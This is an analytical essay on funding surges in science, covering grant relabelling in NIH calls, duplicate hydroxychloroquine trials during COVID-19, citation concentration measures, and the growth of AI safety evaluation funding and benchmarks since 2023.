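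Researchers have more reason to relabel their work if changing it is expensive. The best-known estimate of that expense is for biomedicine, in *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), which used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues calls on chosen topics. Each call in the study set aside about $2–3 million for a fairly narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children (Myers, 2019, *Scientist led or mission oriented*). NIH staff told Myers that they often used such calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so the subjects were often ones that few scientists had chosen unprompted.

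Myers looked at 20.2 million pairs, each made up of one scientist and one call, and at whether the scientist applied. On average only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application. For each pair he compared the scientist's earlier publications with the text of the call, using a score developed for finding related medical papers:

Sim(a, b) = Σ w_j(a) × w_j(b)

The sum runs over all topics j, and w_j(a) is the weight of topic j in document a. The weight is larger when the topic appears often in the document and rarely elsewhere. Two documents that share an unusual virus therefore score higher than two that share the word "cell".

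Myers then estimated how a scientist's decision to apply depended on how similar the call was to their past work, the money available and the expected number of rivals. The effect of rivals is hard to isolate, because features of a call that the data don't record probably attract many scientists at once. Myers therefore predicted the number of rivals from recorded features of the call and from how close other scientists' past work was to it. This works if other scientists' closeness to a call affects a scientist's decision only through the competition it creates.

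Myers found that expected funding had to quadruple to offset a drop of one standard deviation in similarity. An earlier version of the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year and called the change of direction "qualitatively small". In one of Myers's illustrations, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Using the same species, a close next project would be a dengue vaccine trial, and an average one would be a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus. The average project would need four times the expected funding of the close one to be equally attractive to the scientist.

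Myers wrote in 2019 that scientists would want to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, a change that was common in the data. The average award in one of his samples was about $1.9 million over its life.

Money influenced who applied, but much less than how similar a scientist's past work was to the call. In the versions of the model that put both on a common scale, one standard deviation of similarity changed the chance of applying three to nine times as much as one standard deviation of money. The effect of similarity was concentrated among the closest scientists. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A narrow call therefore draws mostly on people who already worked on closely related topics.

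These figures come from laboratories where a single piece of equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, so fields that need little equipment may be cheaper to redirect. Scientists' preferences and training also add to the cost of changing direction. Targeted calls can still be worthwhile when that cost is high, because Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued these grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

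### Why a new label can be the better bargain

Take an applicant who could either change direction for a call or relabel an existing project. Let B be the value of the grant, p the chance of winning with a genuine proposal, and c the cost of changing direction, which the applicant pays only after winning. Relabelling takes a small effort r, and reviewers catch and reject a fraction q of the relabelled proposals that would otherwise have won. The expected gains are

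changing direction: p(B − c)

relabelling: p(1 − q)B − r

If r is small enough to ignore, relabelling pays better than moving whenever c/B is greater than q. With a $2 million grant and a $1 million cost of moving, relabelling pays better unless reviewers catch at least half of the relabelled proposals. If moving costs more than the grant is worth, nobody moves that far for the money, so the applicants are people whose work already fits and people who make it appear to fit. A 30% change seems to cost more than the average NIH award is worth.

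The calculations leave out honesty and reputation, which stop many researchers from misdescribing their work. But these are weaker deterrents when the definition is so broad that the new label is literally true. A broad definition, whether of nanotechnology or of AI safety, reduces how much applicants must change their work to qualify, and they may not have to change it at all.

Myers didn't measure relabelling. If it was common among his applicants, his estimate is probably too low for the money needed to get scientists to actually change topics, because some who seemed willing to take up a very different topic for the money had only changed their wording.

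Crowding discourages applicants to some extent. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, summarised a working version of the paper and reported that scientists treated one more competitor as equivalent to about $80,000 less in award money. Crowding could therefore partly limit itself, provided that scientists can tell how many others will apply.

### What interviews add

Application statistics show who applied but not how they decided what to write. In *The Art of Getting Funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, who had come to depend more on outside grants as university budgets shrank. The physicists had developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research. These strategies differed between the two countries, because funding conditions differed, and between top scientists and the rest. Laudel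 reports that adaptation affected the content of the research, including its quality and how innovative it was.

So a funder can't assume that applicants who adapt have changed only their wording, because some also change the work, and not necessarily for the better. A later review, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023), sorts those responses into changing the funding environment, finding ways to obtain resources, deciding how to use them, and adapting the content of research. Relabelling would fit best under obtaining resources, and a real change of topic under adapting content. One researcher could easily do both, for instance by writing a proposal around the call and then spending part of the grant on an older project.

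Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, cites evidence that researchers in competitive funding systems tend to fit their agendas to the available programmes and avoid risky projects. If so, a funding call meant to open up a neglected subject may mostly attract proposals for the safest work on it.

Interviews can miss relabeling because scientists may be reluctant to admit that they renamed a project, or may have come to believe that the new description was right all along. A funder also needs evidence from documents.

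### Comparing abstracts without the keywords

One way to test for relabelling is to delete the programme's vocabulary from an applicant's new abstract and earlier papers, then compare them. If they are nearly identical, the applicant has probably relabelled the earlier work.

Suppose an analyst counts the terms platinum, catalyst, surface and nano in each abstract. A chemist's earlier work has counts of (2, 2, 1, 0). The table compares these counts with those of two invented proposals, using the cosine similarity described for the ELK contest.

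| New proposal | Term counts | Similarity with "nano" | Similarity without "nano" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same catalyst project, new label | (2, 2, 1, 4) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| New project on surfaces | (0, 0, 3, 4) | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The first proposal looks like a considerable change of direction only because it includes the keyword. Before reading any proposals, the analyst should use the text of the call to settle which words to delete from them, including obvious synonyms.

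Funders have also used automatic text comparison to measure how relevant applications are. The National Cancer Institute (2012) scored 754 applications to its Provocative Questions programme, a call for research on 24 chosen questions about cancer, by how closely their text matched the question. These scores help staff find relevant applications, but they go up when an applicant borrows the funder's words. A proposal deserves a closer look if it has a high relevance score but is almost unchanged from the applicant's earlier work once the funder's words are removed.

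High similarity is normal, though, because scientists mostly continue what they were doing. The score therefore needs a baseline, such as the similarity between each applicant's previous projects, or between past and new work among people who applied to an open competition. The test also can't assess someone with no earlier papers, and an applicant can evade it by rewriting the whole abstract.

The worst mistakes in checking for relabeled work involve honest newcomers whose old skills fit the new problem. An expert in electron microscopy might spend ten years studying cracks in metals, then want to find out why tiny catalyst particles clump together. The instrument, the metals and most of the technical terms would stay the same, but the question would be new and the funder might badly need the skill.

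Suppose 100 people apply. Twenty have relabelled old projects, 40 are honest newcomers of this kind, and 40 have changed their work more visibly. If the test flags 90% of the relabellers (18 people), 60% of the honest newcomers of this kind (24) and 5% of the remaining applicants (2), only 41% of those flagged have relabelled. A funder who rejected everyone flagged would turn away more honest newcomers than relabellers.

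### Checking the reference list

A researcher who takes on a new problem normally has to read about it, so the funder can check how many of a proposal's references are new to the applicant and where in the proposal they appear.

For example, a proposal cites 40 works, 34 of which also appear in the applicant's last three papers. The other six are two government reports on nanotechnology, three general reviews and Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture on building at very small scales, which writers on nanotechnology often treat as the field's starting point. All six are in the opening paragraph, and the plan of work cites nothing new. If about 30% of this applicant's references usually change from one paper to the next, a change of 15% suggests the call made little difference to the science.

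The position of new references matters because adding six to an introduction takes a few minutes. New references in the methods are harder to fake convincingly, especially references to results that the project would test or build on.

The microscopist would look suspicious here as well, because the best references for the instrument haven't changed. A young field also has few papers to cite, so in the first year or two of a programme, researchers who have moved into it may still rely on their old literature. And someone who has only relabelled their work could find a collaborator from the new field to supply the references.

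The reference check and the abstract comparison therefore tend to be wrong about the same people, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The funder could ask applicants flagged by both what they would do with this grant that they would not do without it. The microscopist can name an experiment on clumping particles, while someone who has only changed the wording will find the question harder to answer.

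### Following the label after the money ends

The remaining test is only possible after the grant ends. If a researcher drops the label from their papers but continues the underlying work, the label was probably there for the funder. If they drop both, the grant may have funded real work that they couldn't afford to continue.

Myers compared NIH applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of budget limits unrelated to their proposals. Peer reviewers judge proposals by scientific area, but separate institutes fund them, so one institute may be able to fund a proposal that another would have to turn down. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

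That pattern doesn't prove relabelling. The score compared topics, so a scientist who did what the call asked and then went back to an earlier subject would produce the same pattern. A temporary change may be all the funder wanted, if the project answered the funder's question.

Rejected applicants offer a quicker version of the test, because someone who adopted the label only for the grant should drop it soon after the rejection. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science*, studied targeted calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Applicants' research moved towards the topic of a call more than the research of comparable scientists who did not apply, but funded and rejected applicants moved at a similar rate.

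This counts against the simplest explanation, that researchers borrow a vocabulary for one application and drop it if they are rejected. Preparing a proposal may have changed what applicants worked on, or they may already have been moving toward the topic. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have fully separated these two explanations. Rejected applicants might also have kept the topic in order to try another funder. In any case, a funder that tracked only successful applicants would credit its grants with a change that rejected applicants also made.

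Researchers may also drop the label for innocent reasons. Once every materials laboratory works at the nanometre scale, they may stop mentioning it. Relabelling can also go undetected, because researchers who have relabelled their work have no reason to drop the label while it retains its prestige or other funders still pay for it.

### Why the lead time can't be computed

Neither of the two dates needed to calculate a lead time for nanotechnology can be established. The alarm would require relabelling rates, calculated at the time, for nanotechnology and several other fields. Nobody seems to have published such a set of rates. Grodal's articles run to 2005, but she gathered them to study how communities used the label, so their dates don't show when a funder could have been warned.

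The acknowledgement date is just as uncertain. Selin's 2006 remark, published in a social science journal, is about how hard nanotechnology was to define, not about crowding or low output. Treating it as the field's own acknowledgement would give a precise but meaningless lead time.

The agencies in the National Nanotechnology Initiative could have compared abstracts and reference lists within weeks of closing their first calls for proposals. Following the label would have taken much longer. If grants awarded in 2001 had faded on the NIH timetable, the change would have become visible in about 2005 or 2006, after the agencies had made several more rounds of awards.

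## COVID-19 research: duplicate trials and concentrated citations

Checking for relabelled work can take a funder years, but duplicate clinical trials can be found within days because the leading medical journals will publish a trial only if its researchers listed it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. Data therefore became available sooner for COVID-19 than for the other five surges. The clearest case of crowding in COVID-19 research is hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug that many doctors hoped would treat or prevent the disease.

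### Hydroxychloroquine in 2020

The monthly figures come from STAT's *Data show panic and disorganization dominate the study of Covid-19 drugs*, which used the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Ten studies of COVID-19 treatment or prevention were due to start in January and 43 in February, when hydroxychloroquine and other drugs showed promise in cell cultures.

Another 99 studies were due to start in March. French researchers reported encouraging results from a non-randomised study of the drug. President Trump praised the drug on 19 March, and on 28 March the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its emergency use in hospitals. That month, researchers at Oxford set up RECOVERY, a trial that tested several drugs at once in hospitals across the UK.

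In April the number of trials due to start jumped to almost 400. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), by Janiaud, Axfors and colleagues, reports 689 trials by 9 April, 110 of them on hydroxychloroquine. *Open science saves lives* reports 218 hydroxychloroquine trials by 26 April. But according to *The Rise and Fall of Hydroxychloroquine*, the first 12 reports, which covered 3,543 patients in total, gave no clear support for continuing to use the drug in hospitals.

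The RECOVERY trial showed on 5 June 2020 that hydroxychloroquine did not benefit hospital patients with COVID-19. *Statement from the Chief Investigators of the Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy* (Horby and Landray, 2020) reported that 25.7% of the 1,542 patients given the drug died within 28 days, against 23.5% of the 3,132 who received usual care alone. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% lower risk of death to a 26% higher one. By 24 June, STAT had found 1,200 COVID-19 trials in the US registry, one in six of them on hydroxychloroquine or the closely related chloroquine. The World Health Organization (WHO) announced on 4 July that its own large trial had also found no benefit.

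Emergency funding is much harder to track month by month than the trials. RECOVERY's coordinating centre had a grant of about $2.5 million from two British public funders, or roughly $230 for each of its first 11,000 patients, though hospitals also had their own costs. In the United States, David Boulware of the University of Minnesota failed to get federal funding for a placebo-controlled trial of whether hydroxychloroquine prevented infection. *'Desperation science' slows the hunt for coronavirus drugs* (MPR News, 2020) reports that he spent $5,000 of his own money on the pills. In early June, he reported that the drug did not prevent infection.

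### When the registry would have raised the alarm

The rule of 2.5-fold yearly growth doesn't work for COVID-19, because nobody was studying the disease in 2019 and any number of trials is more than 2.5 times zero. With the minimum of 100 used for adversarial examples, the trial count would have triggered the warning by 9 April 2020 at the latest, 57 days before RECOVERY's result. Janiaud and colleagues published their count later, but anyone could have searched the trial registries that day.

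The acknowledgement date is less certain. Mike Clarke wrote on the BMJ's website on 21 April about avoiding research waste in the pandemic, and the journal ran an editorial on this in May, but both titles refer to COVID-19 research in general. STAT's analysis of 6 July singled out hydroxychloroquine and quoted Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, complaining that researchers had put too much emphasis on a few treatments. The lead time is 12 days if measured to Clarke's article and 88 days if measured to STAT's. Someone may well have made the point about hydroxychloroquine before July, so 88 days is an upper estimate.

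Topic share would have given no further warning, because hydroxychloroquine kept roughly the same share of trials while the total number grew very fast. The drug had 16% of the trials on 9 April and, with chloroquine, about 17% on 24 June. *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019* gives 143 of 674 trials on 8 June, or 21%. These counts used different registries and definitions, but none suggests that the share doubled after April.

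A registry also allows a more direct measure of crowding, because each entry states how many patients the researchers plan to enrol:

R = patients planned for a question / patients needed to answer it

If 20% of untreated patients die, a trial needs 906 patients in each arm, or 1,812 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts deaths by a quarter. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* gives a median planned enrolment of 120 patients per trial in its April count. If the 110 hydroxychloroquine trials had each planned to enrol only that many, their total would have been 13,200 patients, about 7 times the number needed for one such trial (R ≈ 7). Some of those trials tested prevention or treated milder illness, which require larger trials because deaths are rarer, so the true ratio for hospital treatment was probably lower.

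By late June, COVID-19 researchers planned to enrol 237,000 people in trials of the two drugs, 35% of all the volunteers they hoped to find. That is enough for about 50 comparisons as large as RECOVERY's, although STAT's count includes the full planned enrolment of trials that also tested other drugs.

Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had only seven studies, with 13,600 planned patients, 12,000 of them in RECOVERY. The drug cut deaths among patients on ventilators by a third. Nobody knew that in April, but the imbalance in trials was already a reason to think another hydroxychloroquine trial would add less than another steroid trial.

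### Trials too small to inform

STAT found that 39% of all the trials planned to enrol fewer than 100 patients. *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials of hydroxychloroquine* (Fincham, Hohlfeld and colleagues, 2024) identified 192 randomised trials of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine as a treatment. The target enrolment was 100 patients or fewer in 83 (44%) of the 187 trials that stated one.

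A trial of that size could detect only a huge effect. With 50 patients in each arm and the same assumptions as above, about ten would die without the drug and seven or eight with it. The standard error of the difference is

√[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85)/50] ≈ 0.076

so the true difference of 0.05 is only two-thirds of a standard error. The trial would have about a 10% chance of finding a statistically significant result.

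Running many trials also produces false successes. If the drug did nothing and researchers finished all 143 trials in the June count, about 2.5% of them, or three or four, would show a significant benefit by chance. A doctor who saw only those would wrongly conclude that the drug works.

Trials of the same disease also compete for patients. Prescrire, a French medical journal, reported that the European trial Discovery had recruited 916 of its planned 3,200 patients by mid-September 2020. Competition may not fully explain the shortfall, since volunteers also lose interest when a drug looks less promising. More than 1,200 health workers joined a University of Minnesota hydroxychloroquine prevention trial in two weeks, but then sign-ups nearly stopped and the researchers halved their target of 3,000.

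Small trials can still be useful if someone pools them. WHO's December 2020 recommendation against hydroxychloroquine drew on 30 randomised trials with 10,921 patients, according to *Clinical Evidence Informing Treatment Guidelines on Repurposed Drugs for Hospitalized Patients*. RECOVERY's comparison alone had 4,674 patients, 43% of the total. Pooling depends on results being published, and Fincham and colleagues found no public results by October 2022 for 135 of the 192 hydroxychloroquine trials they examined.

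### What a registry shows, and what is lost without one

Registries list trials that are still being planned, so they can reveal duplicates while there is time to merge or cancel them. In late June 2020, about 38% of the 1,200 trials, or some 450, had not begun enrolling, and funders or hospitals could have stopped them before any patient was treated.

Registries also make matching easier because their entries put the main features of a study in separate fields, whereas a funder comparing free-text proposals has to rely on text similarity. In *Extent and nature of duplication in PROSPERO using COVID-19-related registrations*, Beresford, Walker and Stewart (2022) compared entries in a registry of systematic reviews, which are studies that gather and assess all the research on a question. They compared the population, treatment or exposure, comparison, outcome and study design in each entry,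 and examined close matches further. Two trials of one drug with different patients would match on some of these fields but not all, so a funder could tell them apart from true duplicates.

The registry records are incomplete and sometimes out of date. Fincham and colleagues found 77 trials with results in peer-reviewed journals, 39 of which were still listed as "ongoing". Only some of those 39 had that status because the published results were interim. Some researchers never register their studies, and *Open science saves lives* points out that others learned of these studies only when the results came out.

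A registry can prevent duplicate studies only if someone reads it and has the power to act. *Redundant trials can be prevented* argues that Europe's rules on authorising clinical trials can provide that power. The United States took until January 2021 to plan large, organised trials of existing drugs (The New York Times, 2021), nine months after the problem was visible in the registries.

Alignment research seems to have no equivalent registry. A funder can search its own applications, but not those sent to other funders or the plans of company laboratories. It usually learns of a duplicate from the preprint, after somebody has paid for the work, and never learns of one that nobody writes up. A funder that relied on published results in October 2022 would have found only 57 of the 192 hydroxychloroquine trials. Alignment funders could avoid some duplication by listing the projects they fund,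 with the question, method and start date in separate fields.

### Parallel bets in an emergency

In March 2020 nobody knew which drug would work, and testing one at a time would have led to more deaths. Researchers were arguably right to test many at once.

Researchers are more likely to find a drug that works if they test many drugs than if they keep testing the same one. Suppose each of 20 drugs independently has a 5% chance of working. If researchers run one adequate trial of each, there is a 64% chance that they test at least one drug that works (1 − 0.95^20). If they run all 20 trials on the same drug, the chance is 5%. A second or third trial of a drug is a useful check on the first, but the twentieth adds very little.

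Still, not all hydroxychloroquine trials addressed the same question. RECOVERY's result did not show whether the drug could prevent infection or help people who were ill at home. Ruanne Barnabas of the University of Washington told BuzzFeed News that she ran a prevention trial partly because India was already using the drug for prevention without robust evidence. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* describes a British trial in patients outside hospital. The trial found no evidence that the drug reduced admissions or deaths, but regulators closed the hydroxychloroquine arm early, and it was too small to be conclusive.

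If uncertainty justified the trials, researchers should have stopped launching new ones once the results of the large trials were known. *The Rise and Fall of Chloroquine/Hydroxychloroquine as Compassionate Therapy of COVID-19* counts 354 registered trials by 25 December 2020, 136 more than the figure for 26 April. But the two counts may cover different registries, and part of the increase came before RECOVERY reported its results.

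Fincham and colleagues provide a cleaner test. In a February 2021 review, Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that the drug had little or no effect on deaths and that researchers should not start further trials. Only eight of the 192 treatment trials (4%) were registered after that. Most researchers evidently did stop, which supports the defence, but the test is lenient because the review came eight months after RECOVERY's result. A stricter test would count the treatment trials in hospital patients registered between the result and the review, and the registries hold the data for it.

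The emergency therefore justifies much of the rush in March and April, but not the size of the trials, because researchers could calculate the number of patients needed to detect a given effect as easily in March as in June.

### Two measures of citation concentration

Most research has no registry, but nearly all published papers have citation counts. Let c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ be the citations to n papers, from the least cited to the most, and let C be their total. The top-1% share is

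T = citations to the m most-cited papers / C

where m is n/100, rounded up. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, takes every paper into account:

G = Σ (2i − n − 1)cᵢ / (nC)

The Gini coefficient of citations is 0 when all papers have the same number of citations. When one of n papers has all the citations, it is (n − 1)/n, which is close to 1 in a large field.

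Take ten papers with 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20 and 60 citations, 100 in total. One per cent of ten papers rounds up to one paper, so T = 60/100 = 60%, though with so few papers this is really a top-10% share. For the Gini coefficient, the multipliers 2i − n − 1 run from −9 for the least-cited paper to 9 for the most-cited, in steps of two. The sum is

0 + 0 − 5 − 3 − 2 + 3 + 15 + 40 + 140 + 540 = 728

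and G = 728/(10 × 100) ≈ 0.73. If the top paper kept its 60 citations and the other nine divided the remaining 40 equally, T would still be 60% but G would fall to 0.50. The top share misses inequality among the other papers, which matters if a funder wants to know whether newcomers are being read.

### COVID-19 and the most-cited papers

Ioannidis, Bendavid and colleagues (2022), in *Massive covidization of research citations and the citation elite*, measured COVID-19's share of citations across all recent science. Among 5.7 million items published from January 2020 to 1 August 2021 and indexed in the database Scopus, COVID-19 accounted for 4% of the items, 20% of the citations and 98 of the 100 most-cited papers. In general and internal medicine, it accounted for 79% of the citations.

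COVID-19's share of the 100 most-cited papers fell quickly from one publication year to the next. As of that April, COVID-19 papers made up 97 of the top 100 published in 2020, 76 of those from 2021, and 43 of those from 2022. Early counts also exaggerated their share, because COVID-19 researchers were citing one another within weeks, while most papers gather citations over many years. By August 2024, only 65 of the 100 most-cited papers from 2020 and 24 of those from 2021 were about COVID-19, according to *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature involved 2 million authors*.

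Citations were also spread unusually unevenly across COVID-19 articles. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* reports a mean of 16.0 citations per COVID-19 journal article and a standard deviation of 131.8, or 8.2 times the mean. For other articles from the same period, the standard deviation was 4.7 times the mean.

This doesn't necessarily mean that later researchers added nothing. The eight most-cited papers in the Scopus data were early descriptions of the disease from China, and almost anyone writing about COVID-19 had a reason to cite them. Citations are also a poor guide to whether a result is right. Ioannidis and colleagues note that some very highly cited papers claimed benefits for treatments such as hydroxychloroquine that later studies did not confirm.

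### Larger fields are more concentrated

A high level of concentration may also reflect nothing more than the size of a field. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in the Web of Science from 1960 to 2014. The database sorts papers into 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they counted the citations that new papers gave to others in the same subject, and compared years with few papers to years with many. Electrical and electronic engineering shows the pattern:

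| Papers published a year | Share of top 0.1% | Share of top 1% | Share of bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The Gini coefficient in the largest fields was about 0.5. The list of leading papers also changed less from year to year. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in those with 100,000.

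Chu and Evans suggest two reasons why citations concentrate in large fields. Readers with too much to read fall back on papers everyone knows, and new ideas arrive so fast that they crowd one another out before any can spread. If these kinds of crowding explain the pattern, large fields may be progressing more slowly than their output suggests. But the data can't rule out other causes. A young field may settle on a fruitful set of founding papers that then attract more researchers, in which case its success causes both the concentration and the growth. Chu and Evans discuss this possibility in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* and report that field size still had an effect after they allowed for the passage of time.

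A funder should therefore compare a direction only with fields of about the same size. Suppose a field publishes 50,000 papers a year and its most-cited 1% receive 14% of citations. That share is 5.4 points above the engineering figure for 10,000 papers but 2.1 points above the figure for 50,000, so more than half of the apparent excess comes from size. Chu and Evans have published the number of papers and the Gini coefficient for each subject and year. Their data cover 241 subjects, so a funder has a good chance of finding the 19 comparison fields needed to keep false alarms to 5%.

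Matching on size is harder for a direction that has just grown rapidly. A direction that has gone from 100 papers a year to 650 in two years has very few older papers to cite, while a subject that has produced 650 a year for decades has thousands. The new direction's citations will therefore concentrate on those few papers even if every new paper is original. The funder would need to match on growth as well, which leaves far fewer comparisons, or wait until the new papers are old enough to have been cited.

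## AI safety evaluations since 2023: a funded direction still growing

Nobody can yet say whether the rush into AI safety evaluations has gone too far. Governments began setting up institutes to test AI models in 2023, most of the recorded money followed in 2024 and 2025, and it will take years to learn how valuable the tests it paid for were. It is fairly easy to say when the rush into hydroxychloroquine went too far, because researchers knew within months that the drug did not help hospital patients.

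### What an evaluation measures

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, or how readily it does so. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so anyone can compare models.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause serious harm. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step network attack designed by the UK AI Security Institute. Other benchmarks test which requests a model refuses. HarmBench tests whether it refuses to carry out 510 harmful behaviours, while XSTest tests whether it wrongly refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) groups both under refusal, although a model that refused everything would score perfectly on HarmBench and terribly on XSTest.

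A refusal rate doesn't show how often a model causes harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest combining it with how common each kind of request is in real use:

frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence of the request

In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and a slightly smaller share, 95.1%, of those for hateful or toxic text. The hateful requests were also nearly three times as common, so per 100,000 requests of all kinds, the formula gives about 1.1 harmful answers about self-harm and 6.9 containing hateful text. Most benchmarks rely mainly on the refusal rate or a similar measure. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 used a pass or fail rate as their main or only measure, and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

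### The money on record

The arXiv keyword dataset lists no grants for evaluations before 2024. It then lists about $96.7 million, nearly all from 2024 and 2025.

| Funder | Amount | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5 million | Budget of CA$50 million over five years |
| Australia's AI safety institute | $19.7 million | Budget of A$29.9 million over four years |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10.0 million | 2024 |
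| Schmidt Sciences | $10.0 million | 2025, for the science of evaluations |
| EU AI Office | $9.8 million | €9.08 million |
| AI Safety Fund, run by an industry body | $9.2 million | Two rounds, for biological, cyber and agent evaluations |
| Open Philanthropy | $1.5 million | One grant |

Government bodies account for $76 million of this, or 79%. The Canadian and Australian entries, which make up 58% of the total, are whole programme budgets. They average about $12 million a year over their terms, and the institutes presumably spend some of that on work other than evaluations.

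The absence of grants before 2024 is just as misleading. ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, started in 2022 and Apollo Research in 2023, so someone was already funding this work. If Open Philanthropy funded evaluations in 2023, those grants are either missing from the dataset or listed without a specific direction.

The funding total for evaluations also depends on how grants are classified. The dataset counts the UK's £100 million AI taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, as field-building. Counting it under evaluations would raise their total from $96.7 million to about $222 million. The dataset's compiler compared each direction's papers with its grants and found that evaluations were close to the field's average in papers per dollar. Including the UK money would cut that figure by more than half, and a funder might then conclude that the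 direction had more money than it could use. Funders should therefore settle such classification questions before comparing directions.

### Counting benchmarks and papers

The keyword dataset's compiler charted evaluation preprints by year but did not give the yearly figures, so a funder who wants to know what share of all safety preprints they make up has to rerun the search. Benchmark counts are a rough substitute. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 safety benchmarks released from 2018 to 2026, 57 of them in 2023. The other yearly counts below are calculated from the percentage changes that Solanke reports. The last column divides each year's benchmark count by the keyword dataset's count of safety preprints.

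| Year | Benchmarks released | Safety preprints | Benchmarks per 100 preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14 | 427 | 3.3 |
| 2023 | 57 | 890 | 6.4 |
| 2024 | 47 | 2,191 | 2.1 |
| 2025 | at most 38 | 3,813 | at most 1.0 |

The number of benchmarks grew 4.1-fold in 2023, above the count threshold of 2.5. The count alarm would therefore have gone off in January 2024, before nearly all the funding in the dataset. However, 57 benchmarks falls short of the minimum of 100 a year used for adversarial examples. The ratio of benchmarks to preprints grew 1.95-fold, so the share alarm narrowly failed to go off.

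After 2023 both measures fell, which Solanke interprets as a shift from building benchmarks to refining them. The catalogue may also be missing recent benchmarks that few people have cited. Some of the work has moved to AI agents (models that use tools and carry out tasks), and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) already covers 45 entries. Evaluators also do much work that never becomes a public benchmark, such as testing a company's model before release. A funder relying only on the catalogue would have thought the rush was over while governments were increasing their funding.

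The count is much smaller among conference papers. The conference dataset has 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations from 2019 to 2026, or 2.4% of its 2,328 safety papers. Even if all 55 had appeared in 2026, they would have been 5.5% of that year's safety papers. *Whose Safety?* found 11 such papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. It also found 91 papers on evaluating harm and trustworthiness and 13 on auditing. Together, the three groups made up 5.3% of its safety papers.

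These counts are low partly because of where researchers publish. *Whose Safety?* leaves out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many evaluation papers belong. The conference dataset seems to leave them out too, since its 2025 total of 12,249 papers is slightly lower than the 12,319 main-track papers that *Whose Safety?* collected from the same three conferences. A funder could easily conclude from either source that evaluations were neglected.

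### How much the benchmarks overlap

No one seems to have published a near-duplicate rate for safety benchmarks as a whole. Several reviews from 2025 and 2026 compare benchmarks, but each uses a different test of similarity.

Yu and colleagues compared the kinds of risk that 210 benchmarks cover. Of the benchmarks, 170 test for known risks using fixed methods, such as a list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 are designed to find new examples of risks that researchers already expect. Five cover documented machine-learning failures that safety tests usually omit, such as distributional shift, and two test for behaviour that nobody foresaw.

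So any crowding is probably in fixed tests for known risks. Funding tests for unforeseen behaviour wouldn't necessarily do more good. Researchers may have built only two such benchmarks because they are very hard to design, in which case a third might also add little.

The survey of agent benchmarks also groups them by risk category. Its first author read each paper in full and made the initial assignments using a fixed rubric. Two benchmarks in the same category may still contain quite different tasks, so counting shared categories would exaggerate duplication.

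Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, compared the prompts themselves. They took five benchmarks, converted each prompt into an embedding, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and grouped nearby prompts into six clusters. To measure how distinct the clusters were, they used the silhouette score, which for each prompt is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

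where a is the average distance to other prompts in its own cluster and b is the average distance to prompts in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the clusters are well separated, and a score near 0 means that they run together. The average was 0.47. In a typical case, a prompt would be about half as far from its own cluster as from the next one.

But the clusters represent types of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, and prompts from several benchmarks can fall in the same cluster. The harm types would be just as distinct if all five benchmarks contained the same prompts, so the score can't show whether the benchmarks duplicate one another. The mix of prompts in each cluster is more useful, and it shows that one benchmark concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm, which suggests that they were not simple copies.

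Benchmarks can also contain prompts reused from one another. *SafetyFlow* (2025) introduces an automated system for building benchmarks and compares five existing benchmarks with its own pool of prompts. The comparison excludes identical prompts because the pool already contains material from other datasets. Excluding them makes sense for finding paraphrases, but a funder looking for duplicates would want to count exact copies too.

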